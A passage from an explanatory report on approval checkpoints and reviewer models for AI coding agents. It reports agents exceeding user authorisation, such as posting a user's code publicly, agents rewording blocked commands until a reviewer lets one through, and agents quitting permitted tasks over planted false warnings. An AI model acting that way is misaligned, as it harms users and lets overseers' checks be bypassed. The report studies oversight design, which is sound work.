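Wang and colleagues argue that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of failures rather than removing them, since all 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy. They admit that this is partly because they built the categories starting from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. One level could also still have far fewer failures than the other. The databases don't record whether a checkpoint was in place, so we can't use them to estimate how many incidents checkpoints prevent.

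### Can a checkpoint make people careless?

A checkpoint could in principle make an agent less safe by leading its supervisor to relax. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. People often let a coding agent run so that they can do something else, which probably makes them especially prone to complacency.

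Some accidents fit this pattern. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB's acting chairman told reporters that the crew had relied too much on automation they didn't fully understand, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his final trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time despite 13 warnings. Cases like these show that people relax when automation usually works, but they leave out the accidents it prevented, so we can't conclude from them that it made things worse overall.

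Whether a checkpoint does more harm than good depends on how much it catches and how much attention it displaces. Let p be the share of dangerous actions a person catches without it, c the share the checkpoint catches, and q the share of the remainder that the person still catches once they have relaxed. The shares that get through are:

```
without the checkpoint:  1 − p
with the checkpoint:     (1 − c) × (1 − q)
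```

In the worst case, the person stops looking altogether, so q is zero. The checkpoint then lowers safety only if it catches less than the person used to (c < p).

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode's reviewer caught 89%. Even if everyone had stopped reading the prompts with auto mode on, the share of dangerous commands getting through would have fallen from 86% to 11%. But in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the reviewer caught only about 30% of the unauthorised changes it reviewed. If a careful user would have caught 60% of those changes but stopped looking because auto mode was on, the share getting through would rise from 40% to 70%. The 60% is an assumption, though people who had to approve every action in Yan's experiment did about that well. Complacency is therefore a serious objection to a weak checkpoint,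 but a minor one to a checkpoint that catches most obvious dangers.

The formula assumes that people keep giving the agent the same work, but they may trust it with more, as Yue did when she moved from a test inbox to her real one. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent would have had to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions to cancel out the reviewer's benefit. That would be a large increase for one person's daily work, but it is possible for someone who goes from supervising one agent to running ten unattended.

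There is little direct evidence with agents. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules were less protected, which is consistent with complacency, but they also saw fewer prompts, so the result doesn't isolate a change in attention. The lower refusal rate late in Anthropic's test sessions could equally be due to alert fatigue. A better experiment would give only some people a working reviewer, then show everyone the same dangerous action that the reviewer misses, and compare how many in each group catch it.

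### What feedback a checkpoint should give

Telling people to pay more attention to the mode probably won't help much. Woods and Sarter found that telling pilots to watch the mode display closely, or to call out changes, generally didn't work. They recommend displays that highlight changes rather than only the current state, show what the automation will do next, and let a pilot notice something abnormal at a glance.

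For an agent, this means that the harness should announce when a check turns on or off and what will now run without approval. A label such as "manual mode" isn't enough, because the user has to remember every exception. The branch-cleaning agent's harness could show something like this:

```
Manual approval is on
Delete remote branches       asks you first
Python commands              run without asking (your rule, 3 March)
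"Leave remote branches"      dropped from the agent's context at 14:10
```

The third line is a warning, because a Python script can delete remote branches too. The fourth line would have helped Yue, if her explanation is correct. Ordinary code can produce that line by searching the context for the user's exact words, though this can cause a false alarm if a summary has reworded the rule. The harness should produce the display instead of the agent, because the agent's context may no longer contain any trace of the instruction.

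The harness should also distinguish actions that a reviewer allowed from actions that nothing reviewed, and warn the user before it hands back control. For example, after two refusals in a row, it could show what the agent keeps trying to do, so that the user has some idea of the problem if a third refusal gives them control. Soldani reports that Claude Code can already export records of mode changes and permission decisions. A company can use these to investigate an incident, but a log that someone reads the next day won't prevent an automation surprise.

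Feedback is of little use if the user can't act on it. Yue knew what was happening but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. A stop command should go to the harness, which can block the next action, as well as to the model as a message. It should work from any device that can send the agent instructions. Woods and Sarter also criticise designs that force a choice between full automation and taking over completely, often while the situation is getting worse. Users should be able to suspend deletions, for instance, while the agent continues sorting.

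Users would ignore this feedback if there were too much of it, as the Tesla driver ignored his warnings. Woods and Sarter advise against a separate alarm for every problem and recommend testing any new display with the people who will use it. Users probably don't need to be told about a routine file edit, but they should be told when an agent becomes able to delete something without asking.

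## How often an agent should stop

Every check takes time and uses computation or someone's attention, so a harness can't run all of them before every action. The protection a check gives depends on its error rates, how many actions the agent takes, and which of those actions the check covers.

### Risk over a long session

Suppose each action has a chance p of being dangerous, and a checkpoint has a miss rate of m. A given action then does harm with probability pm, and the chance of at least one harmful action in a session of n actions is

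```
1 − (1 − pm)^n
```

This is the formula from Shen and colleagues' argument about accumulated risk, with their ε split into how often the agent proposes something dangerous and how often the check misses it.

If one action in 500 is dangerous (p = 0.2%) and the agent takes 1,000 actions, the chance of harm with no check (m = 1) is about 86%. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode's reviewer, the chance falls to about 29%. It is still high because a longer session gives the reviewer more chances to miss a dangerous action.

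The formula assumes that actions are independent, so each is equally likely to be dangerous whatever came before, and missing one dangerous action doesn't change the chance of missing the next. Real sessions probably differ. Suppose one session in ten starts with a vague request that makes 2% of its actions dangerous, and the other nine contain no danger. The average is still 0.2%, but the reviewer now reduces the share of sessions with harm only from about 10% to 9.7%, because a bad session contains about 20 dangerous actions and the reviewer will almost certainly miss at least one. The reviewer still stops 83% of the dangerous actions, which matters if each one deletes a different branch, but clarifying the request at the start would prevent more harm.

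Retries also break the assumption. If an agent rewords a blocked command and each version has an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three versions will get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that refused one version will often refuse the next.

### How many alarms are real

A stricter check misses less but interrupts more. Auto mode's fast first stage and its full two-stage review would do this in the 1,000-action session, which contains two dangerous actions on average:

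| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 1.9 of 2 | 1.7 of 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 85 of 998 | 4 of 998 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 29% |
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 12% | 29% |

(The two 29% figures in the last column are a coincidence.)

If the agent handles each refusal itself by trying something safer, 85 false alarms mostly waste time. If a person has to judge them, only about one alarm in 46 is real, and people are worse at spotting dangerous commands when danger is rare and prompts keep coming. They could then approve the extra dangerous commands the agent flagged, which would cancel the benefit of its lower miss rate.

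The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on p, the share of actions that are dangerous. If p were 2% instead of 0.2%, about 18% of the first stage's alarms and 81% of the full review's would be real. The same check is therefore more useful on actions that are more often dangerous, which is the main argument for choosing carefully where to put it.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

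Adding another reviewer looks like an easy way to lower m. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%. The chance of harm in the session falls from 29% to about 6%. But if both misread "clean up" as permission to delete, the second adds nothing. In general, two checks with the same miss rate both miss a dangerous action with probability

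```
m² + φ × m × (1 − m)
```

where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that this correlation averaged 0.39 among nine language models that judged the same 1,000 items. If two of our reviewers had that correlation, 8.4% of dangerous actions would get past both, and the chance of harm would be about 15%. Adding the second reviewer would roughly halve the risk, whereas it would cut the risk to a fifth if the reviewers were independent.

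All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent judges:

```
effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)
```

For k = 9 this gives about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. These models were labelling texts rather than reviewing commands, so the correlation for an agent's reviewers could be higher or lower.

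Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to be wrong in the same places, so passing hard cases from one to the other gained little. The paper lists unwritten conventions among several possible causes. These would be a problem for agents too, because changing the judge doesn't supply a rule that the user never stated.

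A second check is more likely to help if it uses different information from the first, such as a record of who last worked on each branch, or if it doesn't interpret the request, like a server that blocks every deletion.

### Agents that quit or ask

An agent can also choose to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling agents to quit makes them safer, using 144 simulated tasks whose instructions leave out something important. In one, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

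The agents worked under three prompts. The ordinary prompt didn't mention quitting, and the agent sent the money to the first address. Another allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted, and that agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. The strictest prompt required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, unless it had a safe way to continue or to find out more. That agent stopped and asked which address to use.

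A model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the strictest one for the seven models that quit most often:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
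| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 0.88 → 1.24 | 0.94 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17.

The 0.03 figure understates how much helpfulness was lost by quitting, because it includes five open models that quit less than 9% of the time and became slightly more helpful, presumably for some other reason. Among the five models that quit more than a quarter of their tasks, helpfulness fell by about 0.15 and safety rose by about 0.73. That is still a good trade, but the test favours quitting. An agent that makes no risky tool call gets the top safety score, and the instructions in these tasks were all incomplete, so stopping was often right. The study did not measure how often models needlessly quit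 clear, harmless tasks, where a 72% quit rate would make a model useless.

GPT-5 was safer under the ordinary prompt than most of the other models under the strictest one, and it quit only 12% of tasks. Newer models may therefore gain less from a strict prompt.

Asking is usually better than quitting, because the work can continue after the answer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. In one, a user lets an agent look up a programming error on a forum but not post there. The agent publishes the user's code in a reply, then correctly reports how to fix the error. Four models running in three harnesses exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

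Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user something before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent asked (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

This association may not be causal, because the agents chose when to ask. The adjustment covers the subject area but not the individual task, and some tasks may both prompt a question and give the agent less temptation to overstep. Forcing a question in a random half of the harness's runs could settle whether asking causes the difference. The simulated user was also ideal, in that it was always available, refused every overstep the agent proposed, and never got tired of questions. Even if asking does cause the whole difference, agents that asked still overstepped in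 one run out of seven, perhaps because they asked about something else. Waiting for an agent to ask is a weak safeguard in any case, because the models in *DelegationBench* asked less often when acting than when judging.

Users seem to mind more when an agent fails to ask than when it asks needlessly. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. In 276 of the 6,623 failures they found, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have gone ahead.

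These counts don't show which problem is more common. People have little reason to post about a needless question, and users who have switched prompts off see fewer of them. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found essentially no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many people had experienced it. But the survey does support the difference in seriousness. Participants rated the severity of needless asking at 1.93 out of 5, among the lowest of the 23 kinds of failure, while they considered acting without permission both severe and hard to notice.

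Attackers can exploit an agent that stops too easily. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in documents that agents read during legitimate work. An instruction to put caution first raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash abandoned because of the warning from 9.8% to 86.3%. With the same instruction but no warning, it still completed 96% of tasks. Telling agents to check the warning against official records restored much of the lost work, so an agent should verify a reason to stop as well as a reason to act.

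### Spacing checks by time

The simplest way to place checks is at regular intervals. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reviews an agent's results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of work by default, not counting time spent waiting for the user.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how far apart to space checks so that the user spends the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually read the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Frequent checks waste time when nothing is wrong, but mistakes take longer to fix if the user rarely checks.

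A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose the user checks after every k steps and each check takes c seconds. The agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, and inspecting or redoing one step takes t seconds. A mistake then costs about kt seconds, because the user inspects the steps before it and the agent redoes the ones after it. The average time per step spent on checks and repairs is roughly

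```
c/k + e × k × t
```

which is lowest when k is the square root of c/(et). With 20-second checks, mistakes on 2% of steps and 5 seconds to inspect or redo a step, the user should check about every 14 steps. If the agent became four times as accurate, the best interval would only double.

The full model lets these values differ from step to step, so it puts checks closer together where mistakes are likely. In a study with 48 people, its schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The agents were simulated, with fixed speed and accuracy, and the study didn't compare the schedule with a check after every step.

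The model also assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. An agent can crop a photo again, but it can't take back a leaked password. If an action can't be undone, a check 14 steps later is too late to prevent the harm, however efficient the schedule.

### Choosing which actions to check

Agent products differ in when they stop to ask the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Gemini CLI's restricted mode asks before every action, Copilot CLI lets users choose which tools to allow or deny, and Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent ask when its confidence falls below a threshold.

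The table below estimates the time and tokens that the main rules would use in a session of 1,000 actions. It assumes that 200 of the actions are writes and that a reviewer model takes two seconds and reads 20,000 tokens per check. It also assumes that a person takes 16 seconds per check, as people did with short prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The number of irreversible actions is based on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which Claude judged 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers to be irreversible.

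| What gets a check | Checks | Cost with a reviewer model | Cost with a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 33 minutes, 20 million tokens | 4.4 hours | People stop reading |
| Writes | 200 | 7 minutes, 4 million tokens | 53 minutes | Misses improper reading of private data |
| Irreversible actions | 8 | 16 seconds, 160,000 tokens | 2 minutes | Misses damage that someone could undo but nobody notices |
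| Actions the agent is unsure about | Varies | Varies | Varies | Misses confident mistakes |

The actual token bill would be lower, because a server can reuse much of its work on text it has already processed. Splitting the review into stages also saves time. If a fast check takes one second per action and a careful one takes ten, careful review of all 1,000 actions takes nearly three hours. Running the fast check on every action and the careful one on only the 87 it flags takes about 31 minutes.

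Checking only irreversible actions seems like an easy choice, and it also makes a stricter check practical. If both dangerous actions in the session are among the eight irreversible ones, auto mode's first stage would raise an average of about 0.5 false alarms on the other six, given its usual false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The rate would probably be higher for irreversible actions because they look more dangerous, but even three false alarms would be tolerable. Using only the first stage on these eight actions would leave a 12% chance of harm, compared with 29% when both stages review every action.

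This advantage disappears if the rule leaves out many dangerous actions. If it covers only a share c of them, the effective miss rate is

```
1 − c × (1 − m)
```

If only two thirds of harmful actions reach the strict check (c = 2/3), its miss rate rises from 6.6% to 38%, and the chance of harm in the session rises to 53%. The more lenient review of every action would be much safer. Auto mode had this problem in Ji and colleagues' test, where more than a third of the unauthorised changes were file edits that skipped review.

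A harness therefore needs a reliable way to recognise irreversible actions. It can't rely on the command alone, because deleting a branch, for example, is easy to undo if someone else has a copy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It warns that coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also proposes checks before actions that affect people other than the user, which would cover deleting a remote branch even if the team had a backup.

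Having an agent ask only when it is unsure is appealing because it uses a person's time where they know something the agent doesn't. Agents have some sense of when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, and Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An overeager agent may also feel no doubt, and so never ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this with a formula that makes an agent ask if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Even a confident agent then has to ask before permanently deleting anything.

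An agent that judges its uncertainty well still has to decide when to ask for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can all ask the same busy person. Each agent lacks a fact that may be in its records, and it can search for the fact, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fact is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the fact is there, so the chance that the next search succeeds falls to 17%, then 10%, then 6%. At some point, asking the person becomes better than searching again.

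An agent may do better to ask early if it has other work to do while it waits. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on what all of them need, so the agents can't work out the order separately. In simulations, the scheduling method that Wang and colleagues propose reduced the combined penalty for delay, searching and interruption by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. Their model leaves out harm from wrong actions and assumes that every answer is correct, so it is better suited to deciding when to ask a question than whether a deletion needs approval.

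The branch-cleaning agent could list branches and read their histories without any check, and a reviewer model could handle local deletions. For remote branches, the agent should show the user the full list and ask once. A user who gets twelve separate prompts is likely to approve each one quickly, and a branch that doesn't belong is easier to spot in a single list. The agent can ask as soon as it has the list and clean up the local branches while it waits.
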